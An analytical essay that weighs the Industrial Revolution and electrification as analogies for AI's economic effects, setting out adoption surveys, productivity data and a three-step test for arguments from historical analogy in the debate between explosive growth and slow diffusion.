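Some proponents mainly disagree about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Charles Jones, because it expects automation to come earlier. Others expect the weak links to be overcome in stages. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, AI-directed workers and robot factories come first, followed by nanotechnology (machines on a very small scale).

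The likelihood of a bottleneck also depends on the outcome being predicted. Coey (2025) argues that cost disease can hold down total growth while AI transforms large parts of the economy and greatly raises living standards. In the example of cloth and nursing, people get ten times as much cloth although total output rises by only 82%. A forecast that AI will change daily life very quickly could therefore be right even if growth were 3% rather than 30%.

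The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that even if AI could do every task, growth would be explosive only if output rose at least in proportion to the inputs that people can accumulate. If doubling machines and AI workers gave slightly less than double the output, growth would eventually slow. That is true when technology stands still, but Erdil and Besiroglu's model also includes research, and in it growth still accelerates if doubling those inputs raises output by only about 60% (an exponent of 0.68). Limited land or energy, or a lasting need for human workers, could push the figure below that.

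### Measuring the transition in years or in doublings

Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the changes to farming and to industry each took much less time than the previous economy had needed to double. He wrote that the change to farming took a few millennia, compared with a doubling time of about 250,000 years for hunting, and the change to industry took a few centuries, compared with about 900 years for farming.

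In *Flexible Law Wins*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson estimated that past transitions lasted no more than a quarter of the economy's previous doubling time. He took the economy to be doubling every fifteen years now, and expected the next transition to last about five. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he argued that factories can already double physical capital in weeks or months, and that the economy might double every month or so if they could also make substitutes for almost all workers.

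A quarter of a doubling is a rough rule even in Hanson's own model. With his estimates, farming takes about 3,200 years to go from 5% to 95% of the total, and industry takes about 570. The farming transition lasts 1.4% of the previous doubling time and the industrial one 63%. Both are less than one doubling, but the percentages differ more than fortyfold. For a world economy growing at 3%, which doubles every 23 years, they imply a transition of anywhere from four months to about fifteen years.

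The 900-year figure is also doubtful, for the reasons given in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* If farming economies grew by 0.04% a year, they doubled only about every 1,700 years.

It still makes sense to measure diffusion in doublings, because when an economy doubles, about half of its output comes from new capacity, even if nobody scraps anything. An economy growing by 0.1% a year would add only about 10% to its capacity in a century, so a new technology would spread mainly by displacing old equipment. At 3% growth, new factories and firms can adopt the technology from the start, and half the economy can change in about 23 years without any old firm reorganising.

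Steam took about 80 years from Watt's patent to reach its main effect on growth, while electricity took about 40 from the first power stations to the productivity surge of the 1920s. British output doubled about twice in the first period, and American manufacturing output doubled about 2.4 times in the second. The two delays therefore look much more alike in doublings than in years, but this test has only two cases, and one uses manufacturing output instead of total output.

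If AI also took two doublings, that would take a little over 45 years at today's rate of growth, but only about 15 years if AI raised growth to 10% a year. Converting doublings of the changing economy into years therefore requires assuming how much AI speeds up growth. Hanson's rule avoids this by using the doubling time of the old economy.

Other parts of diffusion do not speed up in proportion to economic growth, though faster growth may increase the pressure on them. A doctor's training takes years, a manager's career lasts decades, and a legislature meets as often in a fast-growing economy as in a slow one. Doublings are the better unit for delays that new investment can overcome, such as building power stations or starting new firms, and years are better where existing people and institutions have to change. AI faces both kinds of delay, so a forecast based only on Hanson's rule is probably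 too short, and one that copies steam's eighty years ignores how much faster the world economy now grows than Britain's did in Watt's time.

Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who defended gradual acceleration against Hanson's separate modes, has defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. AI Impacts set out to check this definition against historical estimates of world output. In the fast two-sector example, output never doubles in a single year, but successive doublings take about 9.5, 3.9 and 3.0 years. Each takes more than a quarter as long as the one before, so even growth that approaches 30% a year can arrive gradually when a fast sector has to grow within a slow one.

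## Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms used AI, but firms that used it employed about 78% of American workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, takes these figures from two different surveys. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta weights each firm by its number of employees, and firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers.

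This difference explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Census researchers, weights the Census data by employment, which raises the share from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. The rest presumably depends on who answers and what they count as use. Allen points out that the Atlanta survey goes to senior executives, who may feel pressure to report that they use AI. In a third survey, 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

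These figures are so far apart that people can make AI's spread look fast or slow by choosing which one to cite. A fair comparison with an earlier technology has to use the same measure for both.

| Measure | Counterpart for electricity | How fair the comparison is |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Factories within reach of a power line | Poor, because most AI users already had a computer and the internet |
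| Any use | Factories with at least one motor | Good for personal computers and the internet, since surveys of their users exist |
| Amount of use | Motors' share of factory power | Rough, because surveys count people's hours and not the work AI does |
| Reorganisation | Factories laid out for unit drive | The most relevant comparison, but consistent figures are lacking |
| Effect on output | Output per hour worked | Good, though other causes also affect it |

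### The share of firms using AI

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about AI used in any business function. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. When the wording changed, reported use in manufacturing rose by 159%, from roughly 5% to 12% of firms. In professional services, where office work is the product, it rose by 47%.

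The two series therefore can't be joined, as the writer Dror Poleg warns beside his chart of them. The figures below for September 2024 and 2025 follow from the growth Allen reports. The range for the winter and spring comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The first and last figures for the new question come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

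| Date | Question | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Producing goods or services | about 6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
| Early November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Any business function | 17–20% |
| Late September 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |

Use appears to have nearly doubled in two months only if the change of question is ignored. On the new question alone, the share rose by 7.3 percentage points in under eleven months, which is still fast. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve in which the odds grow at a constant rate, as in the two-sector model, half of American firms would use AI by about the end of 2028 at this pace, and the climb from 10% to 90% would take about nine years. Electric motors' share of American factory power rose between 1909 and 1929 at a pace that implies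 about 37 years for the same climb.

AI seems to be spreading about four times as fast as motors did, but the two measures differ. A firm counts as using AI if anyone there used it for business in the past two weeks, while a factory that bought one motor barely changed the share of power that came from motors. The AI data also cover only eleven months. In September 2025 the asset manager Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI use declining at large companies. Willison (2026) redrew it a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. On the survey's new question, use had risen steadily in firms of every size and had reached 40.7% in those with 250 or more employees.

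Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. According to TechInformed, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that in 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

### First use compared with the computer and the internet

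Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) call AI's adoption speed "unprecedented" in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They note that electricity took over 30 years to reach farm households after reaching cities, and that the personal computer took 20 years to reach a majority of American homes after its first mass-market version in 1981. The internet took about five years to reach a level of use that AI reached in two. Appel and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells AI, but the comparison with the internet comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

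The farm example is weak evidence of how quickly people take up a new tool, because farmers had to wait for power lines. Bick, Blandin and Deming made a fairer comparison in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). They looked at the share of people using each technology a similar number of years after its first mass-market product, which for generative AI was ChatGPT in November 2022. Overall use of generative AI had spread faster than use of the personal computer or the internet, but use at work had spread only about as fast as the personal computer did.

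The finding on AI use at work is more relevant to economic growth, and it weakens the claim that AI has no precedent. Even the faster overall spread is partly due to people having spent the previous forty years buying computers and getting online.

The choice of starting date also makes AI's spread look faster. Researchers built the first neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in the 1950s, and counting from then would make AI's spread slower than electricity's.

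### Why Narayanan and Kapoor are unimpressed

In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor apply their distinction between deployment and diffusion to a widely shared chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks such as Instagram and Facebook, which are of little use until a user's friends join, and with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. Two months is also too short for users to change their working habits. Narayanan and Kapoor add that growth soon slowed, since ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later.

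The early slowdown in ChatGPT's growth did not last. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had 800 million weekly users. The point about the chart still holds, because a person who asks one question about a recipe counts as a weekly user.

Their best example is "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and do much better on hard questions. Almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day, though hundreds of millions of people had access to them.

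In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to think for longer, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that this raised the use of thinking models dramatically. A change in the product thus removed much of the delay within months. In their own scheme, the problem belonged to product development and not to the slow adaptation of people and organisations. Makers of electric motors could not rearrange their customers' machines remotely in this way. The example shows that access is a poor measure of use, but it gives little reason to expect diffusion to take decades.

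### Amount of use and reorganisation

In Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, and 12% used it every day. Both shares had grown by about a third in a year, so daily users stayed at about 29% of all users.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Even if every hour with AI saved another hour of work, an executive with a 40-hour week would save less than 4% of that time.

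Hours of use become a worse measure as AI does more without supervision. An engineer in 1910 would have measured a motor's importance by its horsepower, not by the minutes a worker spent switching it on. Appel and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which users of Anthropic's Claude handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. They had changed the model that sorted the conversations, but still found a clear rise when they repeated the analysis with the older one. Among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, 77% of uses were automated. These are one company's customers, many of them programmers, so the figures are better evidence that automation is increasing than of how common it is overall.

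Reorganisation is harder still to measure. The consulting firm McKinsey asks companies each year whether they are "scaling" AI agents, which are systems that independently carry out tasks of several steps. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said yes in 2026, up from 27% a year earlier. In smaller companies the share stayed at 22%, according to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026). A company that says yes may have redesigned its work around agents, or it may have added them to existing procedures, as a factory might have replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts.

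Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 owners who had been through its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI in August 2026, up from 56% in 2024. Only 18% of those users said they had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for such a programme are probably keener on new methods than most, so the share of all small businesses using AI is likely to be lower.

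One of McKinsey's findings suggests faster change. About 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. Narayanan had said that replacing standard business software with custom-made programs would take decades. Deciding against one purchase is a small step towards that, but about a third of respondents' organisations had taken it within about four years of ChatGPT's release.

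Appel and colleagues identify an obstacle that resembles the old factory buildings. Complicated tasks need information about the company, which may be in scattered files or employees' heads, and some firms will have to modernise their records before AI can use them. Modernising is expensive, though Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with a version of the argument that AI could speed up its own diffusion.

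AI has also spread unevenly between countries. Claude use per working-age person was 4.6 times the world average in Singapore, 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. The technology reached all three within a few years of its invention, but the gap in use resembles the one economists found for earlier technologies.

### Effects on output

Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Among McKinsey's respondents, 37% reported a positive effect on operating profit. These findings are compatible, because a firm can earn slightly more from one AI project without a noticeable change in output per worker.

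The executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. That annual gain would be slightly more than steam contributed at its peak but far less than explosive growth would require, and the executives making the forecast have not yet seen an effect. They expect AI to reduce employment over the same period, while their employees expect it to increase employment.

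Software is the best place to look for AI's effects because programmers adopted it early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Narayanan's division of software work into three equal parts comes close to predicting the 30%. If writing code takes a third of the time and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, a team can complete about 27% more projects. The match is partly luck, because the 180% is the largest effect they found, and coding activity also rises when people write more code for the same product. Software that firms build for their own use may not appear among releases or downloads, so the gap between the 180% and the 30% could exaggerate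 how much of the work goes to waste. But the gap is hard to explain without some bottleneck after the code is written, and checking is a likely one. Fullstory reports that 80% of the digital professionals in one survey spent more time reviewing AI's work.

National statistics show faster productivity growth, but AI may not be the cause. Output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Mutikani, in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, cautions that quarterly figures are volatile. Over a full year the rise was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. This would be a considerable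 improvement if it continued, and it has already raised output per hour nearly 5% above the older trend.

The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot have started it. The figures also change after publication. Statisticians revised second-quarter 2026 growth from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change as large as the difference between the two periods.

Part of the recent growth in output is spending on AI. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, revised up from 3.4%. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes the revision to stronger consumer spending and business investment, mostly related to AI. Spending on equipment rose at a rate of 21.8%.

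Labour's share of output also bears on the parallel between land before 1800 and labour today. Workers received 53.0% of the output of American non-farm business in the third quarter, the smallest share since records began in 1947. If AI reduced the economy's dependence on labour, this share should fall. But it also falls whenever pay rises more slowly than productivity, as happened over the previous year, when real hourly pay grew by 1.0%. Tariffs, energy prices or workers' weak bargaining position could also cause this. The share would have to keep falling for many years before the decline resembled what happened to land.

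### AI that speeds up AI research

Proponents of explosive growth expect AI to help design better AI. Steam engines pumped water from the mines that supplied their coal, but they did not help design better steam engines. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in AI's abilities. They suggest that forecasters who expect a long wait should revise their assumptions if AI does more than half of AI research substantially on its own, or can complete several-week software projects without help.

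The AI companies are best placed to measure this, and so far almost all the figures are their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, according to ratings made by its own models. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human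 intervention.

These companies have reasons to present their progress as fast, and each chose its own definition. Sarma and colleagues note that competition makes companies reluctant to publish comparable measures, and recommend that they agree on a standard. Anthropic's 26% can't be compared directly with the suggested 50% threshold, because leading work under supervision differs from doing it alone.

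Even if the figure is right, it implies only a modest speed-up. Suppose the work Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, while everything else takes as long as before. The researchers would get through about 35% more work. Supervising the AI and waiting for computers to run experiments would reduce that gain. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is much more striking than the current share, but six months of data from a party that benefits from the result is a weak basis for extrapolation. There is less independent evidence, and it is less favourable. In the two case studies that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in their August 2026 essay, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research.

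### Which findings each side expected

Drawing on the history of electricity, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that people would start using AI quickly but firms would reorganise slowly, so gains would lag behind use. The few hours of use, the small number of firms reporting gains and the bottleneck after coding all fit this prediction. The speed of adoption by firms is also consistent with it, because they never claimed that first use would take decades. The quick fix for thinking models and the early moves to replace purchased software fit less well.

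People who make the growth argument predicted that AI would begin to do AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, but if the companies' figures are accurate, it has probably moved closer quickly. The prediction was based on a view of what AI can do and did not depend on the rise in growth after 1760. That rise also gave no basis for predicting how soon firms would reorganise.

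National productivity figures are consistent with both slow diffusion and explosive growth. Neither steam nor electricity had much detectable effect in its first four years, so anyone reasoning from either technology should expect a small effect in the fourth year after ChatGPT. Proponents of explosive growth can attribute this to a J-curve or to the limits of present AI. Disappointing profits are consistent with both views for the same reason. The gap between code output and software releases might help distinguish between them, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to persist as AI improves, while those who think AI can remove its own obstacles expect it to close.

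## When one historical case can support two lessons

The figures for AI's first few years of wide use fit both slow diffusion and an eventual acceleration in growth, so people keep turning to the Industrial Revolution to decide between them. Each side takes something different from it. Being selective isn't a fault in itself, because every analogy leaves out most of its source. But an author who applies the rise in growth to AI and leaves out the slow spread of technology, or does the reverse, needs a reason that they would also accept from an opponent.

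### Similarities and causes

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy as tables, with one column for the source and one for the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains her method along with older terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the features the two cases share, and the negative analogy is their known differences. Predictions come from the neutral analogy, which is the features of the source that the target may or may not have.

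| | Industrial Revolution and electrification | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Machines took over work that people had done | AI takes over some of the work that people do |
| Positive analogy | Owners gained most after rearranging production | Firms have to rearrange work too |
| Negative analogy | Users bought engines, shafts and buildings | Most users pay a fee |
| Negative analogy | Before 1800, land was the input that nobody could expand | Labour is the input that nobody can expand quickly |
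| Neutral analogy | Growth rose and stayed higher after the First Industrial Revolution | Unknown |
| Neutral analogy | The main productivity gains took decades | Unknown |

The Industrial Revolution has no definite number of properties, and whoever compares it with AI chooses which ones to include. This makes it hard to apply John Stuart Mill's view that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they will agree in the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the presentation of arguments from analogy as "always partisan", since advocates list similarities and critics list differences.

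Hesse paid more attention to the connections within each column. She held that a shared feature supports a prediction only if it is causally connected, in the source, to the predicted feature. She also rejected any analogy whose target turned out to lack something essential to the source. Physicists once worked out a good deal about heat by treating it as a fluid, but Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

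Her rule is too strict, because how much a difference matters depends on the prediction. People can use AI without new buildings, which weakens the forecast that it will spread as slowly as electric motors did. But that difference doesn't affect whether AI could free the economy from its dependence on labour.

The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two requirements for an argument by analogy. In the source case, the features that both cases share must be clearly connected to the feature being predicted, and no critical difference may stop the same connection from holding in the target case. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, so someone might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. To test the guess, they should identify the assumptions used in the proof for rectangles and check whether they hold in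 three dimensions. A historical case has no such proof, so the assumptions to check must come from a causal explanation of what happened.

John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he argued that facts about the particular subject justify each inference. His book *The Material Theory of Induction* describes a comparison that supported one conclusion but not another. In the 1930s physicists compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. The energy levels they calculated from the way a drop vibrates fitted observation poorly, but the same comparison gave a good estimate of the point at which a large nucleus becomes unstable and splits. They learned this by measurement, without weighing similarities against differences.

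Nobody can yet measure how fast the economy will grow once AI does most work, so the argument has to rest on what people know about causes.

### The same test for both sides

These accounts suggest a test in three steps:

1. Name the cause of the feature in the Industrial Revolution or in electrification, with evidence.
2. Show whether that cause is present in AI.
3. Accept the same kind of reason from an opponent.

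The third step adapts the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that essentially the same problems must have essentially the same solution. If a difference between steam engines and AI justifies setting aside steam's long delay, a difference between coal and AI may justify setting aside the growth break.

The best-supported cause of the growth break is the economy's falling dependence on land. *Explosive growth from substitution* relies on this cause, drawing on the finding by Bouscasse and colleagues that land's weight in production fell by almost half. Their evidence is good, because rents grew much more slowly than output. Whether AI has a similar effect on the economy's dependence on labour depends on how much work it can take over. An AI system that drafts letters for a lawyer makes the lawyer more productive, but the economy remains as dependent on lawyers as before unless the system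 can take over the lawyer's job. So this cause is absent or weak today, but would be present if AI could replace most workers. Even then, it would give much stronger support for some rise in growth than for a tenfold rise, which would require a much larger effect on labour than coal had on land.

It is doubtful that the break in British growth came from a feedback in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* found that estimating a key parameter from more recent data may remove the acceleration that a model of this feedback predicts, and that the model probably overstates how much invention drove growth before modern times. The feedback could still operate in an economy where AI systems did nearly all the research and output paid for more of them. But that expectation comes from growth theory and doesn't depend on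 evidence from eighteenth-century Britain.

The choice of cause also affects what one can extrapolate. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that a sequence of growth modes implies slower growth for now than continuous acceleration would, but possibly a much faster mode later. Escape from the land constraint fits the sequence better, because escaping a constraint raises the growth rate only once. Someone who cites the evidence about land therefore can't also use it to argue that growth will keep accelerating.

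Slow diffusion had several causes, and some apply to AI more than others. The one that applies best is the need for complementary investment, because firms using AI have to reorganise as factory owners did. This is the spending on new layouts, skills and procedures that a machine needs around it. Fixed plant applies only to the companies that build chips, power stations and data centres.

Licensing, liability and professional rules are among the best reasons for expecting AI to spread slowly in medicine and law, but they were not a major cause of the delay in electrifying American factories. The history of the electric motor therefore does not support this argument, and its defenders have to show from other evidence, such as hospitals or air traffic control, that such rules last for decades. They may well be able to. But electricity's forty years are not a guide to how long institutions might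 slow AI, because that delay came mainly from other causes.

### The rise without the century

People who cite the Industrial Revolution as a break in growth often treat the century it took as a peculiarity of the period. This can be reasonable, but it is harder to justify than it looks, because the same measurements give both the size of the rise and its length. World output growth rose about fifteenfold only if one compares the centuries before 1820 with the boom after 1950. At the same proportional pace, a tenfold rise would take roughly 110 years.

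The rise in growth is smaller when measured over a shorter period. By 1780–1801, total British output was growing about 2.4 times as fast as it had before 1760. Output per head was growing little faster, if at all, even between 1801 and 1830. On this evidence, seventy years after the usual starting date of the Industrial Revolution, a British economist with perfect statistics could not have been sure that living standards had begun a lasting period of faster growth. An author who uses the tenfold rise as a precedent for change within ten years is relying on a figure that only holds over a much longer period.

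A proponent can avoid the inconsistency by saying what made the change so slow and showing that AI lacks it. Several candidates are reasonable:

- Steam power stayed expensive until engineers could build safe high-pressure boilers, while the price of a given AI ability has tended to fall quickly.
- Britain's economy added little new capacity each year, so there were few new mills to fit with engines. The world economy now adds far more.
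- Other countries industrialised decades after Britain, whereas a new AI model reaches many countries within days.

Each of these is a reason to expect a shorter transition than the British one, but none shortens it to ten years. Even if the second point is right, some of the delay remains because new capacity still takes time to build. The third point applies much more to access than to use.

Proponents who reason in this way also accept that a feature of the Industrial Revolution does not carry over where its cause is missing. A sceptic can then say that growth rose because coal relieved a shortage of land, and that no such shortage holds back a modern economy. The proponent must answer that labour now limits growth as land once did. This is a good answer, but the argument then depends on whether AI will replace labour, and the fact that growth once rose is no longer evidence by itself.

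### Electricity without the break

The opposite mistake is to treat electricity as the typical case and dismiss the lasting rise in growth that came during the century of steam. Steam and electricity were both general-purpose technologies that spread slowly, so if electricity is evidence of what such technologies do, steam is too. Anyone who leaves steam out has to explain what made that period different.

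Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to addressing this problem in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year growth like that from electricity or the internet, without a radical break. They also think AI may eventually do most mental work, and compare this with the way machines took over most physical work after the Industrial Revolution. They add that people would still have a lot to do, such as controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

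So they carry over the automation from the Industrial Revolution but take their expectation about growth from elsewhere. They are right that human work AI can't do would limit growth. But people also had plenty left to do after machines took over physical work in Britain, and growth roughly quadrupled anyway. Remaining human work is therefore a reason to doubt that growth will reach 30% a year, but a much weaker reason to expect that it won't rise at all.

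They could reply that machines took over much of the physical work only in the twentieth century, through tractors, lorries and electric motors, when American growth stayed at about 2% a year. This is fair, and it makes the twentieth century a better precedent for gradual automation than the nineteenth. But they would still have to explain why the earlier wave raised growth and the later ones did not. If the reason is that only the earlier wave freed the economy from an input that nobody could expand, then they, like the proponents, must ask whether AI will do the same for labour.

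### One growth break and many slow technologies

Modern growth began once, while studies of adoption lags cover as many as 31 technologies and well over a hundred countries. Other things being equal, the lesson with more cases behind it should carry more weight, but Norton shows why counting cases is only a start. Chemists measure the melting point of a few samples of bismuth and conclude that all bismuth melts at 271°C, but nobody would conclude from a few samples of wax that all wax melts at 91°C. The two inferences have the same form, and Norton attributes the difference to the materials, since samples of a chemical element are generally uniform in such properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures.

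Adoption lags all depend on how quickly people and organisations change what they do. Many of the same kinds of organisation will use AI, which gives some reason to expect a delay there too. But past lags range from about a decade to more than a century, and the samples leave out technologies that never caught on. The many cases therefore give quite strong support for expecting slow adoption, but little support for a specific figure such as forty years.

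The Industrial Revolution is a single case of a growth break, and nobody knows whether it generalizes like the melting point of one sample of bismuth, which holds for all bismuth, or like that of one sample of wax, which doesn't hold for all wax. Dozens of countries later grew faster than they ever had, but they aren't independent cases, because they could copy machines and methods that already worked elsewhere. Cold Takes counts the coming of agriculture as an earlier break, which would make two, but the figures for that period are so poor that it adds little evidence.

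Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons have a similar difficulty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Zaidi and Dafoe warn about having only one case and about biases in the historical record. It also finds that authors use the nuclear case for cautionary lessons. A single case can support such lessons, since one disaster is enough to show that a disaster is possible.

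The growth break shows that a long period of slow growth can end. That is enough to make another break worth taking seriously, but one break can't show how often such breaks happen. Philosophers distinguish analogies that aim to show only that an idea deserves investigation from those that aim to show how probable it is. The growth break is good evidence that another break deserves investigation, while the record of slow diffusion can support a rough estimate of how likely slow diffusion is.

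Many cases can also make up for ignorance about causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction, but his argument was still good because so many properties went together. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly can likewise point to dozens of slow technologies without settling exactly why each was slow. Someone who cites the growth break has no such pattern and must get the cause right.

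This gives slow diffusion more weight in forecasting when AI's effects will come. It shouldn't lower the probability that growth will eventually rise, because a hundred technologies that spread slowly are also consistent with a gradual rise in growth.

### Which technologies to compare AI with

The number of cases depends on the class one chooses. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of another success as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. If someone counts the sixteen general-purpose technologies that Baily and colleagues list and credits one of them with a growth break, the rule gives a chance of 2 in 18, or 11%, that the next one will bring a break. If the class is instead "changes that freed an economy from its main fixed input", there has been one case and one break, and the rule gives 2 in 3, or 67%.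 Neither number deserves much trust, since the rule assumes that the cases are alike and that one starts with no other information. But the calculation shows that the choice of class can matter more than any later analysis of the history.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that computers, electricity, cars and aeroplanes did not noticeably raise growth in the leading economies, and that this gives any new technology a low initial chance of doing so. They would not expect explosive growth even from cheap fusion power. But they think AI able to do most or all human work belongs in a different class, because labour is the one major input that people can't increase by reinvesting output. If they are right, technologies that left labour essential would be the wrong comparison for one that replaced it.

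In principle, this reply passes the second step of the test, because it names a difference that affects the cause of growth. But it has three limits. First, it applies only to AI that can replace workers across most of the economy, so it gives no reason to stop classing present systems with electricity and computers. Second, the move between classes is gradual, since looms and tractors also replaced some labour, and an economy can depend slightly less on labour without growing much faster. Third, no technology has yet replaced human labour in general, so the evidence for what would follow comes from growth models. The closest historical parallel is the escape from dependence on land.

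Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they are extending these models beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Someone who agrees with them about the history of steam but trusts track records more than models will choose a lower number. Norton's view that facts settle such disagreements may be too simple here. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects that central disputes about induction concern the standards that inference ought to meet, and this looks like one of them.

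The reply about labour is also weaker on timing than on growth. An AI that can do a whole job might need less reorganisation, because a firm could give it work much as it does a new employee. That would remove part of the cause of slow diffusion, but it would not shorten the time needed to build chips and power stations or change rules that require a human signature.

### Claims that conflict and claims that don't

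Much of the apparent dispute disappears when each claim includes a date or a growth rate. In their joint statement, both sides define strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both accept that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, although Kokotajlo and his colleagues add in a note that it may stop being normal somewhat earlier. Both also accept that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

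| Claim in the growth argument | Claim in the diffusion argument | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rose for good after the First Industrial Revolution | American factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity | No |
| AI will eventually make the economy grow several times faster | AI's full effects will take decades | No, since slow spread can end in faster growth |
| Strong AGI will probably exist within about a decade | People will do many jobs better than the best AI for at least fifty years | Yes, about dates |
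| World output will grow by 30% a year | Growth will stay gradual, as it did with electricity | Yes, about peak growth |
| Strong AGI would bring its main effects within a few years | Laws and organisations would still take decades to adapt | Yes, about dates |

The two sides disagree widely about dates. In the joint statement, Kokotajlo and his two colleagues gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. Yet their forecasts for the few years after 2025 overlapped so much that participants at a July 2025 workshop could not find any strongly held disagreements about that period. Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so high scores alone would be little evidence for either view.

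One of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims links the two lessons more closely than the test allows for. They think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, and such use spreads slowly. If they are right, the causes of slow diffusion would also delay the AGI that could cause a growth break, so one can't apply the lesson about faster growth to AI while dismissing the one about slow diffusion. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think that AI will speed up AI research before it has spread through the economy, which would let the causes of faster growth and slow diffusion operate separately. The history of steam and electricity can't settle this disagreement, because neither technology had to learn its job from the factories that used it.
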